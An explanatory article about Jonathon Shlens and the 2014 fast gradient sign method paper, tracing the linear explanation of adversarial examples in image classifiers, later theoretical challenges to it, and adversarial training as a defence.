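# Jonathon Shlens and the fast gradient sign method for adversarial examples

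## Jonathon Shlens, the puzzle of 2013 and the fast gradient sign method

Jonathon Shlens is a principal scientist and research director at Google DeepMind who works on computer vision and machine learning. He wrote *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) with Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy, then his colleagues at Google, and they posted it online in December 2014. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For example, a photograph of a panda can look unchanged to a person while an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Shlens and his colleagues argued that neural networks make such mistakes because their response to inputs is too close to linear. From this they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that finds a harmful change in one step. They also trained networks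 on the resulting examples as a defence. They did not say who contributed what, so the argument and the method belong to all three.

### From the retina to Google

Shlens came to machine learning from neuroscience. The publications listed on Shlens's website up to 2012 are mainly studies of the primate retina, including several on how its output cells fire together. Those cells, the retinal ganglion cells, carry every visual signal that reaches the brain, and standard models treated each one as independent of the rest. In *Exploring the network structure of concerted activity in the primate retina*, a talk from his time at the Salk Institute, Shlens described recordings from several hundred of them. Pairs fired at the same moment several times more often than expected by chance, and a model with interactions only between neighbouring cells reproduced the pattern. In *Spatio-temporal correlations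 and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008) recorded 27 cells that together covered a small patch of macaque retina. They fitted a model that computes each cell's firing rate from a weighted sum of the light falling on it and of recent spikes, both its own and its neighbours'. Decoding the stimulus with the interactions between cells included recovered 20% more information than decoding without them.

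Before joining Google in 2010, Shlens was a Miller Fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, and a research fellow at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, according to a speaker biography from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. His publication list includes computer vision papers from 2013 onward. There is little evidence that the 2014 paper reflects a neuroscientist's view of artificial networks, although weighted sums are central to both the paper and his neuroscience work. It cites one work of neuroscience, a 2005 study of cells in the macaque's visual cortex. Unlike Goodfellow and Szegedy, Shlens had not previously published on adversarial examples.

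### The puzzle of 2013

Around 2013, machine learning systems began to match people on several benchmark tasks. Goodfellow (2018) recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that mistakes were normal before then, so few researchers were interested in another way to cause them. It was more interesting when a classifier that was nearly always right failed on a picture no person could tell from the original.

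Describing how researchers found such pictures requires two standard quantities, the loss and the input gradient. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, θ, to reduce the loss, J, a number that is high when the model is wrong. The backpropagation algorithm computes how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The same algorithm can compute a slope for each input value, such as a pixel, while the parameters stay fixed. The list of these slopes is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. An attacker can use it to work out which way to change each pixel to make the model's answer worse.

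In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the perturbation, or change to the input, with the smallest overall size that would make a network give an image a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because an exact answer is hard to compute, they approximated it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that takes many steps and uses past gradients to estimate how the loss curves. They repeated the search with different weights on the size of the perturbation. The method was slow, but it worked on every image they tried with every network they studied. They made AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning famous the year before, classify a random selection of photographs as ostriches by making changes that were hard or impossible to see.

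Random noise did far less damage than optimised perturbations. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified half of them correctly. Optimised perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The other surprise was transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, even when the two share no training images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks of the same design on each. Examples made against the first network raised the second one's error to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of equal size. The effect was weak, but these perturbations were just large enough to fool the first network. When the researchers enlarged them by a little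 over half, the second network's error rose to 43%, while its error on noise of the new size stayed under 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues offered an explanation and acknowledged its limits. They wrote that a network's output is a "highly nonlinear" function of its input, and that adversarial examples might sit in "pockets" of very low probability, so rare that a test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to nearly every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although every stretch of it contains some. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later described this view as attributing adversarial examples to "extreme nonlinearity". It fits poorly with a result in the 2013 paper. An average distortion of 0.062 made a plain linear classifier on MNIST get everything wrong, compared with 0.058 for a network with two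 hidden layers. The linear classifier was therefore about as fragile, even though it had no nonlinearity. It is also unclear why two separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places.

Security researchers developed similar attacks while studying how to evade classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013 and posted again four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent on a classifier's score to alter a malicious file until it passed as harmless. Their main test was a detector that counted keywords in PDF files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector could train a copy on only 100 files, attack the copy, and do nearly as well.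 Goodfellow describes this work and Szegedy's as concurrent, though Biggio's appeared in print first. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy's paper, and Goodfellow says he coined it while helping to write that paper.

In the security field, by contrast, many researchers in 2013 were coming to think nonlinear classifiers safer than linear ones, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the subject. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had attacked a nonlinear PDF detector as aggressively as they could and succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files, a robustness they could not explain mathematically. The gradient attack, which both men had helped to develop, then defeated detectors of that kind too. Neither the researchers who suspected nonlinearity of causing the problem nor those who hoped it would solve it had a detailed explanation of why small changes mattered so much.

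### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy began with the simplest classifier there is. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With weights w and input x, the score is the dot product

wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where n is the number of input values. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score changes by wᵀη. The question is how large that can get when η is too small to matter to a person.

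"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" measures the size of a perturbation by the max norm, which is its largest single entry. No pixel may change by more than a limit ε (epsilon), though all of them may change at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose this norm because of the limited precision of digital images. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than one level.

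Under this limit the best attack on a linear model is easy to find. Each pixel contributes its own term wᵢηᵢ to the change in the score, independently of the others, so the attacker pushes each one by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

η = ε·sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces every positive weight by +1 and every negative one by −1. (The published text prints sign(w) alone at this point; the ε is missing by mistake, as the authors' next line shows.) Every term is now positive. If the weights have average size m, ignoring their signs, the score rises by εmn.

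If a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by ε, about half of the terms raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. When the weights are of similar size, the remaining change is typically about εm√n. The aligned perturbation therefore changes the score √n times as much as the random one, although it moves no pixel further.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has three colour values per pixel, so n = 150,528. If the average weight is, for illustration, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. The random one shifts it by about 0.027. In a model that converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a drop of 10.5 lowers a 99% probability to about 0.3%, while a drop of 0.027 leaves it at 99%. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same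 pattern in their experiments, where noise was nearly harmless but a chosen perturbation of modest size did severe damage.

Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The linear model responds most to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger. Their argument assumes that the average size of the weights stays roughly constant as inputs are added. If models with more inputs have smaller weights, the shift grows more slowly than n, although the advantage over random noise is still √n.

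The choice of norm determines how an attacker distributes changes across features. Biggio and colleagues had limited the total change summed over all features. Against a linear detector, that limit leads to the opposite strategy from the max norm: the attacker changes the feature with the largest weight as far as it can go, then moves to the next. Goodfellow later defended the max norm for images, arguing that it prevents this concentration. An attacker who can put all the change into a few pixels can erase a stroke of a digit or draw a new one, which changes the correct label.

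### From the linear model to the fast gradient sign method

Shlens and his co-authors hypothesized that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear that an attack designed for a linear model should also work on them. They pointed out that engineers build networks to be nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its response consists of two straight pieces. Designers of older networks with S-shaped units took care to keep those units in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.

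To carry the attack over, one replaces the network near the input x by its best linear approximation. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. For a small perturbation,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ.

The first term on the right is fixed. The rest is a dot product between η and g, so the problem is the one just solved, with the gradient in place of the weights. The perturbation that raises the approximate loss most, while moving no input value by more than ε, is

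η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

and the adversarial example is x + η. That is the fast gradient sign method. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

The published derivation contains a slip that has confused readers. It describes linearising the loss "around the current value of θ", but θ stays fixed during the attack, and the loss is linearised in x, around the current input. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used collection of attacks, describes this step correctly but leaves the sign function out of its formula. Without the sign function, pixels with steep slopes change a lot and the others barely change, so ε no longer limits the change to each pixel.

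The method is fast because it computes the input gradient only once, with one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas L-BFGS needs many such passes for every image. Taking the sign also discards the size of each slope, so the step is equally long whether the loss is steep or nearly flat. Biggio and colleagues had found that their gradient descent often stalled against neural networks because the score hardly varied far from the boundary between classes. The drawback of FGSM is that it does not look for the smallest change that causes an error. It changes every pixel whose slope is not exactly zero by the full amount allowed, and the step may fail if the loss bends sharply within that distance.

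### A worked example

Logistic regression, a linear score followed by the logistic curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is small enough to attack by hand. Take four input values, weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and no constant term. The input is x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and its true class is the positive one. The score is

1.0 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.9,

and σ(0.9) is about 0.71, so the model gives the right answer with 71% probability.

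For a positive example, the loss is −log σ(wᵀx) and its gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − σ(wᵀx))·w, which here is −0.29 times the weights. Each component of the gradient has the opposite sign to its weight because lowering the score raises the loss. With ε = 0.2, the attack runs as follows.

| Weight | Original value | Slope of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
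| −1 | 0.2 | +0.29 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.87 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| −2 | 0.4 | +0.58 | +0.2 | 0.6 |

The new score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.7. The probability of the true class falls to 0.33, so the model picks the wrong class. The score has dropped by 1.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights (0.2 × 8).

Four values can each move up or down by 0.2 in sixteen ways, and only two of these flip the answer, so even here a random choice would usually fail. But with only four inputs, the attacker needs a change of 0.2, which is large compared with the values. An invisible change needs thousands of inputs to flip the answer.

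In this example, the straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.46, but it actually rises by 0.76 because the loss curves upwards. The direction is still the best one available, since the loss of a logistic model always rises as the score of the true class falls. Goodfellow and colleagues note for this reason that FGSM is exact for logistic regression. It is not guaranteed to be exact for a deep network.

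### The panda and the first attack results

The paper's best-known figure shows the method applied to GoogLeNet, a Google network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The network labels the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding 0.007 times the sign of the input gradient, a pattern that looks like coloured static, changes the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network labels the static alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

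An ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image once GoogLeNet has converted the pixels to its own number range. The two printed pandas look alike because, as Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture used for publication. The demonstration therefore assumes an attacker who can feed numbers directly to the network. Someone who had to save the panda as an ordinary image file first would lose the perturbation. This did not weaken the authors' argument, since their complaint was that the network responds to differences finer than the image format can record.

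The panda is a single picture, and the paper gives success rates only for smaller datasets. These are the figures, all for models of 2014 or earlier with no defence:

| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

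Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. A network of this kind misclassifies about 1% of unaltered digits. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

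These values of ε are not comparable with the panda's. MNIST pixels run from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink, so 0.25 is a quarter of the whole range, or about 64 of the 256 grey levels, and the change is easy to see. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justified it on the grounds that nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink, and a shift of a quarter doesn't obscure which, so people can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow later added that the changes were never meant to be imperceptible, and that ε should be as large as possible while the correct label stays the same. By his figures, leaving out the 1s, even the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes differ by 0.76 in at least one pixel, so a limit of 0.25 is well short of turning one digit into another.

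For CIFAR-10, the 0.1 doesn't translate directly into brightness, because the authors had preprocessed the images. The preprocessed values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the change was about a fifth of the typical variation in the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation. If networks were highly nonlinear, a single long step in a straight line should not work nearly nine times out of ten. This inference is reasonable but loose, since the step only has to end somewhere the network is wrong, and on MNIST the step is long. They also found that rotating the input slightly towards the gradient produced adversarial examples just as reliably, so the result did not depend on the sign function.

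## The linear explanation and its tests, 2014 to 2026

Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of their one-step attack as evidence of linearity, and also looked for linearity directly. They used it to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models and why networks confidently label pure noise. Later work supports parts of this account, but the claim that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples has not held up in its original form.

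### The evidence of 2014

Shlens and his co-authors moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction, varying ε from negative to positive, and plotted the maxout network's score for each of the ten digits before the conversion to probabilities. The scores were clearly piecewise linear in ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of values. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the plot is informative only because the pieces are long enough to see. The plot covers only one image, but it counts against the 2013 description of adversarial examples as "pockets", since they filled a continuous stretch of the line. On the linear view, a perturbation only has to point roughly along the input gradient and be large enough.

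To explain transfer, they proposed that networks trained in the usual way all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. That classifier ends up with similar weights whichever part of the data it sees, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is aligned with another's. They tested this by making adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and showing them to two shallow models. One was softmax regression, which is linear. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores each class by how close the input x lies to a learned centre μ:

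p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)),

where the matrix β makes the value fall towards zero with distance. Such a model can be confident only near its centres.

When the maxout network erred, softmax regression gave the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Those figures largely reflect how often each model errs. When both models erred, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Random guesses among nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. The gap between the two shallow models supports the hypothesis, but the RBF network's agreement is harder to reconcile with it, because that model was chosen for its nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that the RBF network is itself partly linear. It could also mean that all three models respond to the same patterns in the data. Goodfellow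 and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer.

The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of digits attacked with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network had been highly confident in its mistakes. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and the authors could not train deep ones well. Every model with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack had a high error even on its training data. The authors suspected a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack. Without an accurate deep RBF network, they could not show that nonlinearity solves the problem.

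The same reasoning applies to rubbish examples, which are inputs that belong to no class. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a point far from every real image should receive a confident label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed Gaussian noise to several classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Model | Training images | Error on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
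|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |

The RBF result fits the linear view well. The softmax regression result fits less well, because softmax regression, the only fully linear model in the table, erred far less often than the deep network with the same kind of output. A maxout network trained on noise made no errors on such noise, but one gradient sign step from a noise image still fooled it.

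Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two rival ideas. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, misclassified 91.1% of examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made against only one member. The second was that a model that learns what real inputs look like would resist adversarial examples. A multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that misclassifies 0.88% of clean digits, misclassified 97.5% of adversarial ones. They noted that other forms of generative training might still work.

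### The tilted boundary

The 2014 argument rests on a sum that grows with the number of inputs, n. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that the ordinary signal grows too. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the perturbation's effect, wᵀη, and the signal, wᵀx, both increase in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of total length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel, that is about 0.16 in both cases, so the classifier was no more fragile with fifty times as many inputs.

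They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker must shift the right half's brightness past mid-grey, at which point a person would change their answer too. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples.

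In Tanay and Griffin's account, vulnerability depends on the angle of the class boundary. Suppose two classes sit at +1 and −1 on one axis, x₁, while a second value, x₂, stays within 0.001 of zero. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ classify all of this data identically. An attacker has to move x₁ by more than 1 to change the class under the first score, but can do so under the second by moving x₂ slightly more than 0.01, because the boundary is tilted close to the data. Tanay and Griffin showed that such a tilt reduces accuracy by almost nothing when the data barely vary in the tilted direction. In their experiments, linear classifiers tilted this way when training penalised large weights only weakly.

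The objection refutes the idea that high dimension alone makes linear models fragile, but not the claim that an aligned perturbation is more effective than random noise. The tilted classifier is still linear, and it is fragile because it puts a very large weight on a direction in which real data hardly vary.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved the claim about rubbish examples for networks of rectified linear units (ReLU networks), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. For almost any input x, as a number α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the scores change linearly with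 α, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the probability of one class approaches 100%. The proof needs only the weak condition that no two classes have the same linear part in a region.

Hein and colleagues also proved that an RBF network, by contrast, gives every class nearly equal probability far from its training data. Both results match the 2014 table. The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images, because their pixels have a fixed range and an attacker cannot scale them up forever. The Gaussian noise used in 2014 did leave that range. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) contains a proof that adding a suitable extra class prevents this overconfidence, because the extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

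### Fragile but useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training gives weight to directions an attacker can exploit because those directions help with the task. They defined a feature as any function of the input and called it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse it. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so models learn to use both kinds.

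In their main experiment, they picked a target class for each ordinary training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A slightly altered image of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. They then trained new networks on it and tested them on normal, correctly labelled images.

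| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because learning from the visible image would lower accuracy there. If all dogs are labeled "cats", a network that learns from the visible dog will call real dogs cats. The networks still scored 43.7%, so some adversarial perturbations must contain real evidence about the target class that people cannot see.

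The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two networks trained on similar data will find the same fragile features, so an attack on those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled dataset made with one standard network. The standard network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this dataset. This explanation is close to the 2014 idea that separately trained models learn similar weights because they generalise, but does not require the models to be linear. It would also explain why the RBF network agreed with the maxout network so often.

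Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have found the only cause of adversarial examples. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. A network cannot learn to classify real images from these examples.

### Steepness and curvature

The most direct challenge to the phrase "too linear" came from studies of robust networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that training a network further on adversarial examples made the loss much closer to linear around test images. To test whether this change itself improves robustness, they trained networks without adversarial examples but with a penalty on changes in the input gradient over a short distance. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, with ε at 8 of the 256 brightness levels, accuracy was 0.0% for an ordinary network,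 36.3% for one trained with the penalty, and 43.7% for one trained on adversarial examples. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, obtained a similar result on a larger scale. They defined local linearity by the worst error of the straight-line approximation within ε of an image:

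γ = max |J(x + η) − J(x) − ηᵀ∇ₓJ(x)|, over all η with no entry larger than ε.

When γ is small, the loss is nearly linear. Training that penalised both γ and the slope reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet under strong attack at ε = 4/255, the best result at the time, and was five times faster than adversarial training.

If linearity makes networks fragile, why does more of it make them robust? Much of the conflict comes from using one word for both steepness and curvature. When the loss is exactly linear within ε, the attack raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. At ε = 8/255, an average slope of 0.001 lets the attacker raise the loss by about 0.1, which is nearly harmless. An average slope of 0.1 lets the attacker raise it by 9.6. Both functions are perfectly linear, and only the steep one is fragile. Qin and colleagues proved the general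 version: for any allowed perturbation,

|J(x + η) − J(x)| ≤ |ηᵀ∇ₓJ(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right measures steepness and the second curvature. If both are small, no attack within ε can do much.

The two sides were also describing different functions. The 2014 argument is mainly about class scores, while the later studies measured the loss, which can bend sharply even when the score is linear. For example, if a logistic classifier gives a correct image a score of 5, its loss is about 0.007 and almost flat. An attack that lowers the score by 10 adds 5 to the loss, while the straight-line estimate of the increase is only 0.07. Penalizing the curvature of the loss forces such a model to make its score less steep.

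This also explains why Qin and colleagues found that a small γ can be enough without a separate penalty on slope. The loss cannot fall below zero, so if it is nearly linear around a training image and close to zero there, it must also be nearly flat. Otherwise, a step against the gradient would make it negative.

Even with this distinction, some of the 2014 account conflicts with later measurements. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ε at 4 brightness levels. The network still classified 38.0% of images correctly after FGSM, but only 0.2% after an attack of twenty small steps. If the scores were close to linear over that distance, the extra steps should have gained little. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every linear piece of a network on the path between an image and its FGSM version. They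 found many pieces, more than in a random direction. Averaged along the path, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250%.

Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation. They are right if the assumption is that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the network, or even that the slopes at the two points are nearly the same. But the attack can work without either condition, because it only needs a direction in which the loss ends up higher. For ordinary trained networks, the linear approximation is accurate enough to find such a direction, though not the most harmful one.

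### Proofs for random networks

The 2014 linear explanation is more accurate for untrained networks than for trained ones. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied a network with random weights that classifies inputs by the sign of its output, which is typically about 1 in magnitude. They proved that, with high probability, one step along the gradient flips the sign. The step's length is roughly the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the step is about a quarter of one per cent of the input's length.

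*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the analysis to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends it to a wider range of activation functions. In the latter, too, the gradient step becomes vanishingly small relative to the input as the dimension grows. These proofs confirm that networks can be fragile to a single gradient step without peculiar data or overfitting, but they cannot explain why training fails to remove this fragility.

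### Feature averaging and superposition

Recent theory has concentrated on what training does to the weights. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer ReLU network that learns to separate two classes, each made up of several clusters of points. The cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d. A robust solution exists in which each hidden unit detects one cluster, but they proved that gradient descent instead gives each unit weights that are roughly the average of many cluster centres.

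Suppose a unit's weight vector w is the sum of p cluster centres. Its dot product with any one of them is d, and its length is √(pd), so a perturbation of length d/√(pd) = √(d/p) cancels the unit's response. For a unit that detects a single cluster, the perturbation must have length √d. With 100 clusters, the averaging unit can therefore be fooled by a perturbation one tenth as long. Li and colleagues also proved that the same kind of network becomes optimally robust if its training labels name the cluster instead of only the class. The robust and fragile networks are thus built from the same piecewise linear units, but differ in what they learned from their labels.

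Another line of work starts from superposition, a network's use of overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions are not at right angles, activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small effects into a large one, much like the small pixel changes in the 2014 argument. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggested that this may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained small models to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-sized image network, Gorton and Lewis measured only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only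 indirectly. They had no way to change superposition in that network to test its effect on robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They mainly tested a model that is linear from input to class scores, with a narrow middle layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred more often between separately trained models that arranged their features alike. The transfer rate rose from 5% with uncorrelated inputs, which allow many arrangements, to 98% with strongly correlated inputs, which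 force nearly the same arrangement.

This model is linear whether or not it is fragile, so the experiment supports Tanay and Griffin's point that linearity alone is not enough to make a model fragile. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a refinement of the 2014 one. They argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible and that the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they attribute a feature's fragility to how the network encodes it, not to the feature itself. Both this work and feature averaging favour explanations based on what networks learn, with small changes adding up through the dot product.

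It is unclear how much superposition explains about adversarial examples in practical networks. The formula for the best attack on a linear model holds with or without superposition, and the 2026 review cautions that the formula alone cannot establish superposition as their source. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between classes in the final layer with the pattern of successful attacks. The correlation was 0.89 when they forced ten classes through two dimensions, which reduced accuracy on clean images to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16 and accuracy was 89.3%. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 in networks without a forced bottleneck.

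## Adversarial training and the paper's influence, 2014 to 2026

Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples in 2013, but finding the examples with L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every step of training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) describes this practice, called adversarial training, as still the most reliable known defence. However, networks trained with the 2014 version often fail against attacks stronger than FGSM.

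### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to reduce a mixture of two losses:

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. They weighted the two equally, with α set to 0.5, and did not look for a better value. The examples change during training because the attack uses the network's current parameters, but each training step treats the perturbation as fixed. The slope of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how new parameters would change the perturbation. Smoother attacks avoid this problem, but training on them improved test accuracy much less.

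On MNIST, a maxout network trained with dropout, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting, misclassified 0.94% of clean test digits. Adversarial training lowered this to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors in 10,000 digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Four of five runs reached an error of 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%. The average, 0.782%, was the best result yet reported for networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and its error was 1.14%.

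The gain in robustness was much larger. At ε = 0.25, error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of examples made against the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the examples were made against itself. This is odd because an attacker using a network's own gradient should do better than one using another network's.

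Training on random noise was no substitute for training on FGSM examples. A network trained with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε misclassified 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise rarely makes an image harder to classify.

### Logistic regression and L1 weight decay

For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, which shows how adversarial training differs from penalising large weights. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the score be wᵀx + b. The ordinary loss is ζ(−y(wᵀx + b)), where

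ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

is the softplus function. It is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. As with any linear score, the best attack moves every input value by ε. It lowers y(wᵀx + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)).

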